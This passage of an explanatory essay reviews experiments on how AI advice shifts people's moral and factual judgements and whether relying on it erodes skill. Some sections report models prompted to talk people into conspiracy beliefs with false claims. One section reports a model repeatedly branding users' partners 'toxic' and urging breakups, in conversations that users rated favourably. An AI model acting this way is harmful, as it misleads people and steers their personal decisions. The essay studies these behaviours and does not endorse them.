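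The experiments were also limited to political issues, and the researchers had told the models to persuade, which people asking about a laptop presumably haven't done. The results don't supply the percentages in the worked example, because researchers can't score most policy positions as true or false. Conspiracy theories are easier to score. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, also by Costello and others, in which models talked people into conspiracy beliefs. If models can do both, a model's success in convincing you about a conspiracy is weak evidence that the model is right.

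### Hearing the other side

An obvious remedy is to also ask for the best case against the conclusion. Suppose exactly one of two opposite claims is true, and you ask each of the two systems from the worked example to argue for both. The results below assume that whether one case convinces you is independent of whether the other does.

| | System that convinces you of 20% of false claims | System that convinces you of 90% of false claims |
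|---|---|---|
| Only one case convinces you | 77% of the time, and that side is right with probability 0.99 | 14% of the time, and that side is right with probability 0.68 |
| Both cases convince you | 19% of the time, leaving you at 0.50 | 86% of the time, leaving you at 0.50 |

In the few remaining instances, neither side convinces you. Hearing the second case usually settles the question with the weaker persuader, but with the stronger one you usually learn that you can't tell, which is useful to know if you were about to take the $300. Opposing cases also help with selective reasons, since asking for the points in your uncle's favour should produce all five.

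Opposing arguments from the same model won't help if it argues weakly for the side it disfavours, or if both arguments rely on the same false fact. Consulting a second source is better than asking the same model again, provided the source doesn't share the model's errors. Even then, if both sides convince you, you still have to decide what to do with the laptop.

### Trying the reason on new cases

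You can also test a reason by applying it to another case. Suppose the model says that you may sell to the stranger because a promise lapses when a much better offer comes along. By the same reasoning, a landlord who promised you a flat could let it to someone who offered much more. If you think he would wrong you, you should either give up the reason or find a relevant difference between the cases. This catches bad principles that sounded good in the first case. You can similarly test the model's explanation by removing the promise from your description and seeing whether its advice changes.

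The test can't detect a false report about the price of laptops or a consideration that nobody has mentioned. It also works only if you have a firm view of the new case that doesn't come from the argument you are testing. The person who has learned to see boundary violations everywhere will think her theory fits each new quarrel. She needs a case that could count against it, such as one in which she was the relative asking for help.

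### Waiting

Waiting a day before you act gives you time to look up the price, talk to your uncle and think of objections. This is sensible when long messages arrive faster than anyone can question them. It also lets the pleasant feeling of clarity fade, and you may then notice that you can't reconstruct an argument that seemed unanswerable the night before.

Opinions drift back over time, but people may be forgetting the good arguments along with the bad ones. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Waiting also doesn't help with claims you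 can't check, and a person who returns to the same chatbot every evening may hear the same one-sided case again before the effect of the first conversation has worn off. If your uncle is coming for the laptop in an hour, you may have time for little more than asking yourself how far you trust the source.

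## What people do when a model advises them

Testing a reason on new cases, or sleeping on it, helps only people who are weighing reasons. Researchers can't directly see whether someone who follows advice weighed the reasons or just took the adviser's word, so they change one part of the advice and measure whether its influence changes. If people rely on the adviser's word, the same text should influence them less when it comes from a source they think poorly of. If the reasons convince them, removing those reasons should make the recommendation less influential.

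### Advice from the first ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and some against. They then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers before asking them to judge a version of the trolley problem. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

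The advice had a large effect on people's judgments of the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing a stranger to his death. When the moral advisor recommended pushing him, 72 percent of people thought it right, compared with 17 percent when the advisor recommended against it. When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. ChatGPT's advice may have been somewhat less influential than the advisor's, since the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it still reversed the majority's view.

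These results cover only the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who barely noticed the advice were presumably less swayed by it. The experiment also couldn't show whether the reasons mattered, because every answer contained both a recommendation and an argument.

### The same advice from better and worse sources

The trolley problem is remote from most people's lives, so Landes and colleagues turned to everyday conflicts such as the laptop sale. In Study 1, 189 UK adults considered six of these conflicts, including whether to skip a birthday party because your favourite band is playing. Each came with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o, recommending either the generous option or the selfish one. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants used a slider to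 indicate what should be done, scored from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous).

People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The name on the advice made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the two advisers were equally influential. Based on the published statistics, the difference between them was about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, nearly as large as the whole effect of the advice. Landes and colleagues preregistered their next two studies, publicly committing to a plan of analysis beforehand, but they didn't preregister this one.

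Other experiments make it more plausible that AI and human advisers influence people equally. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found, in two studies with 1,925 people in total, that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions much as an expert's did. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in any of four studies. In one, people received advice from both at once. When the two disagreed, people's decisions depended on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, rather than on which adviser gave it.

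A label is a fairly weak way to make people doubt a source, and Landes and colleagues used a stronger one in Study 2. They told 490 people that they were helping to test an experimental model called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with special instructions. Participants first gave their own answer to either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then asked AdviceAI for advice on problems they chose themselves. The researchers had instructed the model to give useless advice to roughly half of them. When one of these participants asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, AdviceAI recommended "daily interpretive dance sessions to symbolize harmony" and at least three varieties of potted plant. Someone in the other group with a similar problem got advice on how to raise it with a manager without seeming petty.

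The nonsense had the intended effect on people's opinion of AdviceAI. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated its quality at −33, compared with 38 in the other group. Participants then saw their original dilemma again, with one of the paragraphs from Study 1 presented as AdviceAI's advice. The study's statistical model gives these average changes from their first answers:

| | AdviceAI had been sensible | AdviceAI had been absurd |
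|---|---|---|
| It now advised the generous option | 6 points more generous | 11 points more generous |
| It now advised the selfish option | 18 points more selfish | 18 points more selfish |

The absurd AdviceAI moved people at least as far as the sensible one. This null result is firmer than the one in Study 1. When AdviceAI had a good record, generous and selfish advice moved people 24 points apart, and given the margin of error, a bad record could have reduced that gap by at most about 5 points.

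People can't have been deferring to AdviceAI because of a good record, since half of them had just seen that its record was terrible. They may have judged the reasons for themselves, or they may have treated each answer separately and trusted this one because it looked sensible. After reading it, people in the absurd group raised their rating of AdviceAI's quality from −33 to about 0, so one reasonable paragraph reversed much of the drop in their opinion of it.

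### Recommendations without reasons

Study 3 varied the reasons to try to separate these explanations. All 663 participants dealt with the sensible AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. One group read the usual paragraph, which for the laptop mentioned the fair market opportunity and the uses of an extra $100. A second group read a recommendation to sell for more money without any reasons, followed by a dry summary of the situation that made the text about as long. The third group read that laptops "are known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated at $200, that aliens might abduct the seller to reward his shrewdness, and that fortune-telling squirrels foresaw a legend among electronics.

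| Advice to choose the selfish option | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| With good reasons | About 10 points more selfish |
| With no reasons | 7 points more selfish |
| With absurd reasons | 7 points more generous |

The difference between good reasons and none wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between no reasons and absurd ones was large and clear. (The published averages for the first two groups combined imply the figure of 10.) Landes and colleagues conclude that participants deferred, but not blindly. They think people adopt a recommendation because the model made it, as long as it "seems good enough" and contains nothing obviously wrong. They compare this to running a model's code after checking only that it won't do any damage. They say this may be fine for code or a routine email, but not for moral advice.

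Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently reached a similar result in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). They preregistered the experiment and ran it in May 2023, and a journal published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They took two of ChatGPT's 2022 answers to the question about sacrificing one person for five, and made a second version of each with only the recommendation. Another 1,269 people then judged the footbridge case. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push the man.

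| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 |

None of the differences between advice with and without an argument was significant, though for both sources the gap was slightly wider without one.

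Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome advice, with or without reasons, because it relieves them of an unpleasant choice between two bad outcomes. They didn't measure relief, so this is a guess about motives, but Ikeda's results fit it. People with a stronger fear of making wrong decisions were more influenced by both ChatGPT and the expert, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. The explanation seems less suited to the laptop case. An imaginary choice between an uncle and $100 probably distressed few people, yet they still followed the bare recommendation, though to a much smaller extent.

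### From equal influence to deference

Removing the reasons from the advice did not make it detectably less persuasive. Landes and colleagues argue that it would have if the reasons had been persuading people, and they infer that people were following the recommendation itself.

The first difficulty is that Study 3 could have missed a difference that mattered. Good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons, with a margin of error from roughly 1 point less to 7 points more, so reasons could have doubled the influence of a bare recommendation without being detected. In Study 2, the same paragraphs of selfish advice, from an equally sensible AdviceAI, had moved people 18 points, so an effect of this size can vary a good deal between groups of participants. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues is better evidence here, because by a rough margin of error, ChatGPT's argument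 could have widened the gap by no more than two or three points.

The "good" reasons in Study 3 also weren't very good. In Study 1, participants had rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice. Someone who thinks $100 is a poor reason to let down her uncle can read four sentences about it without being convinced, and that tells us little about how she would respond to a reason she respected. Landes and colleagues chose selfish advice because it had produced larger changes in Study 2, and they didn't test whether generous advice works as well without its reasons. Krügel and colleagues used advice on both sides, but in their earlier paper they had described ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased and not particularly deep.

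The text without reasons may still have suggested some. Landes and colleagues call its summary neutral, but it describes the uncle's offer as "a financial transaction" and the stranger's as "a new opportunity", which is roughly how someone would describe them to persuade you to take the $300. Even a neutral summary could prompt readers to reconsider the case and find their own reasons. This objection doesn't apply to the study by Krügel and colleagues, who left little in the advice besides the recommendation.

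Study 3 also had no group that answered twice without advice. People might give a more selfish answer the second time because the novelty of the dilemma has worn off. There is a hint of this in Study 2, where selfish advice moved people 18 points and generous advice only 6 to 11. If the two kinds of advice had equally strong effects, people must also have been shifting a few points toward selfishness regardless of the advice, which would account for much of the 7-point change attributed to a bare recommendation in Study 3. But the imbalance could also be because most people started near the generous end of the slider and had less room to move that way.

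The missing group also makes the effect of absurd reasons harder to interpret. Participants who saw them moved 7 points away from the advice, whereas someone who notices that advice is worthless should ignore it and keep her first answer. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this shift and treat it with caution. Perhaps people thought that if sentient laptops were the best case for selling to the stranger, there couldn't be many good reasons to do it. If so, they were using the quality of the reasons to draw a conclusion about the dilemma, which is more than checking for warning signs.

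Even if good reasons and no reasons had the same effect, people who received reasons might still have used them. In Study 2, advice with reasons worked when the model had a bad record, and in Study 3, a recommendation without reasons worked when the model had a good record. Both results would follow if people judge the reasons when they have some and rely on the model's word when they don't. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test a recommendation without reasons from AdviceAI just after it had given bad advice, such as prescribing interpretive dance. If people had followed that recommendation too, neither the reasons nor the record could have explained it.

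A different test would give people the reasons without the recommendation. Most persuasion research can't separate the effects of the two. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), for example, about a third of participants reversed their judgement on a trolley problem after a model argued against it. They had learned both that there was an argument on the other side and that the model disagreed with them, and either could have changed their minds.

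One finding holds despite all these objections. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people who read an unexplained recommendation from ChatGPT to push the man were 54 percentage points more likely to approve of pushing him than people who read an unexplained recommendation against it. Drift can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups equally. So a model's recommendation, without any argument, is enough to change many people's answers to a moral question, whether they treat it as evidence or are influenced in some other way, such as by suggestion or permission. The experiments don't show that people ignore reasons when they have them.

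The setting may also have made people unusually compliant. They read a few sentences about someone else's problem, had no chance to argue back, and lost nothing if the answer was wrong. They would probably think harder about a problem in their own family. But someone who has worried about a real decision for a week may be more eager to let a model settle it. In Study 3, the average participant still favoured the generous option after reading the advice. Among people who read advice with good reasons or no reasons, the average rating fell from 25 to 17 on a scale where anything above zero favours the generous option.

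### Trust ratings and influence

People's opinion of an adviser is a poor predictor of how far they will follow its advice. In Study 1 by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's, 58 to 51 out of 100. They also rated him as more trustworthy when the advice was generous. In Study 2, people who had seen AdviceAI produce nonsense moved about as far toward its advice as the other group did. Just afterward, they rated it as much less trustworthy than the other group did and said they were less willing to follow its advice. Participants in the second experiment by Krügel and colleagues rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.3 out of 6 and the moral advisor's at 2.9, but followed both.

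People are also poor judges of whether advice has influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 67 percent thought the other participants would have. But the judgements people said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, in most cases by about as much as their actual judgements did. Krügel and colleagues had assigned the advice at random, so the groups' views beforehand should have been alike.

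Similarly, in Study 3 most participants said the model hadn't affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but their answers didn't change detectably more. A survey in which people say they wouldn't trust a chatbot on moral questions is therefore weak evidence that they would ignore its advice.

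Krügel and colleagues think that people follow the advice first and look for a justification afterwards. Their evidence is that participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than those who followed the same advice, in identical words, from the moral advisor. When the advice came with an argument, the ratings were 4.3 and 3.8 out of 6. They think that people who can't point to ChatGPT's moral authority persuade themselves that its argument was strong.

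A simpler explanation would be that some people follow a moral advisor out of respect, even when the advice seems weak to them, while almost nobody respects ChatGPT enough to do that. ChatGPT's followers would then mostly be people who had found its advice plausible from the start. Krügel and colleagues consider it unlikely that plausibility came first, because they had assigned people to the two sources at random, but random assignment makes only the full groups comparable, not the people in each who chose to follow the advice.

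What people think of the source does sometimes affect how persuasive they find it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had come to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive when it challenged their views on political and economic questions. Bias may be more damaging than incompetence because it gives people a reason to distrust even a paragraph that looks sensible. An answer about interpretive dance shows that AdviceAI can be useless, but a reader can see for herself when its next answer doesn't have the same fault.

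### Beliefs about facts

On factual questions, the evidence a model offers seems to matter much more. The best-known experiments concern conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought facts could hardly change these beliefs because they meet psychological needs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had never heard good evidence about the particular claims that convinced them. They had 2,190 believers discuss a theory of their own choosing with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by an average of 20 percent, as mentioned earlier. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, that he didn't think this refuted the older view. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards,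 and he thought the longings behind it remained.

Those conversations contained evidence, but they were also long, polite and personal, and people may have regarded the model as impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people described a theory they believed and why, and a GPT-4 model condensed each description into a statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100 (82 on average), discussed it with the model, and rated it again.

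| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| They told the model to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
| They told the model to keep its answers short | 13.8 points |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| They told people that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

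Only the last change made a clear difference. Without evidence, the model's replies still stated that the theory was false, but they relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the others. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2 and 903 new participants, the standard conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message reduced it by 11.8. Belief fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs. This group provided the unadvised comparison that Study 3 by Landes and colleagues lacked, and it shows that these believers' views barely changed without advice.

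The null results here have the same weakness as those in the moral experiments. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so politeness or apparent neutrality might matter somewhat. Removing the evidence also meant replacing it with other content, and perhaps some believers disliked being asked to think of the victims. Costello and colleagues found that across conversations, belief fell further when the model relied more on facts and credible sources, while storytelling and rapport made no clear difference.

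Removing the evidence thus reduced the model's influence on belief in conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, whereas removing the reasons from moral advice reduced its influence little or not at all. The reasons were of very different kinds, so this contrast doesn't establish that people think for themselves about facts and defer about morality. Someone who believes that the Moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may learn from the model that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. Readers of the laptop advice already knew that $300 is more than $200. The model had also answered each believer's own reasons, while GPT-4o's laptop advice was not tailored to individual readers.

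A recommendation without reasons may also be more informative in the moral case. People who believe a conspiracy theory have usually heard that it is false, so hearing it again tells them little, whereas nobody had yet told participants what to do about the laptop. A fairer comparison would use moral advice that includes a relevant new fact, such as that the uncle turned down another laptop because he was relying on her. If people followed the bare recommendation just as readily as that advice, the evidence that they defer on moral questions would be much stronger.

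People who responded to evidence could still be relying on its source. In one conversation, the model cited the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as saying that steel had reached 1,000°C. Hardly anyone could have checked that on the spot, so a person who accepted the figure was deferring on that fact, even if she worked out for herself what it meant for her theory.

Costello and colleagues treat deference to the AI and the evidence it gives as rival explanations for the fall in belief. Their results count against the idea that people defer to the AI because it is a machine. Belief fell only about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, and the conversations worked well even for people with little trust in it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports comparable results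 when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The full title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as occurring "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". But people who don't defer to machines as such may still believe most of what any fluent and well-informed speaker tells them, and they would be especially likely to accept an expert's facts.

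A model's factual claims may be false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which people's belief in conspiracy theories rose when researchers prompted models to mislead them. When participants saw a correction of the model's false claims immediately afterwards, they typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. So they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence both times, but they needed someone else to tell them which evidence was false.

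## Whether reliance erodes the ability to judge

Most of these experiments measured what people thought after one session with a model, so they wouldn't show whether prolonged use weakens judgment. Someone who asks a model about every family quarrel for two years might judge the next one well with the model's help but badly without it.

### Vallor's argument

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the worry its best-known form in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She starts with the history of work, in which automation lowered the market value of machinists' and artisans' skills while engineering and office jobs created demand for new ones. She thinks information technology could have a similar effect on moral skill, and discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. She had already raised the worry about armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue*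 (2013).

Applied to moral advice, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral skill needs repeated practice.
2. Handing moral decisions to a machine takes away some of that practice.
3. Becoming better at other things doesn't make up for losing moral skill.
4. So regularly handing over moral decisions costs people something that their other gains can't replace.

The first two premises are those of the argument from habit, and the third concerns how much the loss matters. Vallor writes that we would be "diminished as creatures" if we were "utterly helpless" to act justly and compassionately without machines. This is easy to accept for utter helplessness but less obvious for a small loss. If an advisor made you a slightly worse judge but led you to treat your relatives much better, they might reasonably think it a good exchange. The third premise rules out making up for the loss with other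 skills, but better conduct might still make up for it.

Vallor doesn't claim the loss is inevitable. She sees rich possibilities for technology to improve moral skill, but thinks market and cultural forces currently do little to realize them. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, likewise expects people who delegate moral decisions to lose the skill of making them unless they work to keep it.

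Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. If he is right, an organization could become worse at handling moral questions even if each of its members did as well as ever on a test.

### Taking the advisor away

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai suggest judging whether an advisor has improved someone by imagining "decoupling", in which she can no longer consult it. They ask whether she is then a better moral agent than before she had it. This test concerns what she can still do without the advisor, whereas the survival test for beliefs concerned what a person could still reasonably believe without trusting the source.

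We can't tell from a person's accuracy while she follows an advisor whether her own judgment has improved or declined. Suppose three people each judge 70 percent of moral questions correctly on their own, then spend a year following an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time. All three will be right 90 percent of the time that year. Without the advisor, one might now score 80 percent, another 70 and the third 60. The first has learned from the advisor and the third has lost skill, but their scores during the year were identical because all three were giving the advisor's answers.

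The person who still gets 70 percent is harder to classify. Her score has not fallen in the past year, but if ordinary experience would have raised it to 75 percent, the advisor has kept her from improving by five points. To detect this, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who had no advisor. This missed improvement matters most for young people, who have the most left to learn.

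A single test on someone's first day without an advisor may also exaggerate the damage. She may judge badly that day only because she is out of practice, and her judgment may recover with time, as a leg weakened by a cast can.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Researchers have run versions of this test in subjects where they can score the answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 US adults for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. In two of them, people worked through fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It was preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The third experiment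 did the same with reading comprehension.

| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect in the first row is too large because Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and the AI helped weak participants solve enough to stay in. They kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the other group. The second experiment avoided this problem by using a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which was still statistically significant.

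Liu and colleagues emphasize the skipping, which they interpret as giving up. They suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take. But the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. It could still be the more worrying result for moral questions, which often require someone to stay unsure for a while. However, participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist.

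A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, so people who got answers from GPT-5 presumably did worse because they had missed the practice the others got or had stopped trying. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a software library that none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working alone had run into more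 errors and had to fix them.

Keeping participants from using AI was difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35 percent and then about 25 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, they changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside help, so some of their final scores may partly reflect a chatbot's help.

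AI help with writing seems to leave people's ability to write alone roughly unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people did better with AI on tasks such as drafting a welcoming email or a performance review, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone.

All of these studies were short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. It compares mathematics problems that are easier and harder for AI, and supervised and unsupervised learners. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time people spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. But nobody assigned these learners to use AI or not, so the conclusion depends on how well the comparisons rule out other causes.

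*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't record what they learn. It treats the erosion of learning at scale as unproven. There is even less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study warning that doctors who perform colonoscopies risk losing skill after exposure to AI, but the study was observational.

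### Answers compared with explanations

If judgment erodes because people accept verdicts without understanding the reasons for them, people who ask for explanations should fare better than people who ask for answers. Liu and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment how they had mainly used the AI.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
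| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| None available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the AI for answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had it. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, and perhaps the keener ones chose hints. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had scored about the same beforehand, but that test consisted of three easy problems. The third row shows that self-selection is a serious concern. People who ignored the AI solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for people who weren't offered it, even though they had no more help. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with.

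Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they watched the recordings. Four programmers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two others who had it write their code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86 percent. Two people are far too few to establish anything, but their scores suggest that taking an answer first needn't prevent understanding if the person then asks why it works.

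Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, compared people's conversations with an AI assistant to their later performance without it. In two studies, with 139 and 111 participants, people solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an assistant based on GPT-5.5 and then similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move every time, so its help varied much more in form than in quality. Participants who had put their own reasoning into words tended to play better later (a correlation of 0.36), while those who had asked directly for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Later play also tended to be better when the assistant had explained the position (0.23) and worse when it had told participants the next move (−0.24).

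These correlations are modest, and good players may just have more to say. Still, what people said themselves correlated more strongly with their later play than what the assistant explained to them. Reading a good explanation may not help people much unless they also try to produce one.

In an experiment, Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of self-selection by deciding what kind of help people got. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that unrestricted access raised their scores by 48 percent during practice but lowered them by 17 percent on a later exam taken without GPT-4. Other students had a version designed to support their own work, which Li and colleagues say avoided much of the harm.

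So the form of the help seems to matter, but in these studies, hints and explanations mostly prevented a loss and rarely left people clearly better than those who had worked alone. A student who works alone on a problem with a known answer, and sees the solution after each mistake, already has good conditions for learning, which few people have when they face a moral question.

### Users who hand over moral verdicts

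Vallor's second premise assumes that people delegate their moral judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had another Claude model rate each relevant conversation on several scales, including how far the user left moral judgements to the AI. Occasionally asking for the AI's opinion would count as mild, regularly asking it to decide right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") as moderate, and telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" as severe.

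Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration, which would mean between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases a day. They also rated whether conversations risked distorting users' beliefs about reality and whether users left value-laden actions to the AI. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

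In the moderate and severe moral cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely disputed it. The verdict was most often about someone's character. In some groups of conversations about romantic partners, the model called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, over 15 to 200 exchanges. Users also rated conversations favorably more often when they were classed as moderate or severe, so a company that trains its models on user approval may encourage this kind of use.

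The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated a mild case as moderate would count as agreeing. The researchers also saw only single conversations, not what users did outside them, so they could not tell, for example, whether someone who asked "am I wrong?" forty times in an evening had already spent a week thinking about it.

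Sharma and colleagues studied whether people's judgements and actions reflect their own values, and don't claim to have measured deskilling. Judgements and actions can fail to reflect a person's values without any loss of ability. The researchers also think a person can lose a skill, such as navigating by the stars, without being any less in charge of her life, unless she needs the skill to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Moral judgement is clearly a skill of the kind she needs. They found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a moral judgement at odds with her own values, but they could have detected one only if she had said so in the same conversation.

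### From fractions to moral questions

No study seems to have measured whether people judge moral questions better or worse after weeks or months of asking a model about them. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that most work on moral deskilling is conceptual or reviews other work. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether a model's moral influence lasts for weeks, but it concerns people's views, not their ability to judge. A model could lastingly change someone's opinion about promises without making them better or worse at judging the next case.

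One reason for the gap is that moral decisions have no answer key, so researchers can't count correct decisions about uncles the way Liu and colleagues could count correct answers to fraction problems. They could still test parts of moral skill, such as whether someone who has used an advisor for three months applies the reason from the laptop case to the sofa, gives the same answer when they reword a question, and notices an important fact that nobody has pointed out.

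Such a test would miss part of what the philosophers care about. Howell and Crisp count feeling and practical wisdom as part of the skill, so on their view a person who no longer much minded letting her uncle down could have lost some of it and still pass every test of reasoning. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai define moral improvement in terms of motivation, the readiness to do what one should for its own sake. None of the experiments on fractions, code or board games measured this kind of feeling or motivation.

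The effect on moral judgment may be smaller, because the programmers were learning a library from scratch, while an adult has dealt with promises and hurt feelings for decades. She also keeps practising with colleagues, children and neighbours even if she consults a model, whereas a pupil who copies her homework may get no other practice with fractions that day.

A person who asks a model for moral advice must already have noticed a moral question. Vallor counts this attention to what matters as part of moral skill. Asking for advice still requires it, but you may not use it when a model writes your messages for you. If you ask for a polite note telling your uncle that the laptop is gone, you may never consider whether you should have kept it for him. Sharma and colleagues describe users who had the AI script long exchanges with romantic interests and sent its words almost unchanged. Some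 later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

Practice also teaches less without feedback. People who got a fraction problem wrong saw the right answer on the same screen, but someone who wrongs her uncle may never find out. If people who practice moral judgment unaided often repeat the same mistakes, losing some of that practice does less harm than Vallor's first premise suggests. Most of the feedback people do get comes from those they affect, such as an uncle who goes quiet on the phone. A user who makes her own decision after consulting a model can still learn from his silence, but one who simply followed its verdict may conclude that the model was wrong.

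### What people would have done without it

The control groups in these experiments had to do the work themselves. In ordinary life, people who don't ask a model often ask a friend for a verdict or do whatever comes to mind. Someone who would have taken the $300 without thinking it over loses no practice at judging by asking a model first.

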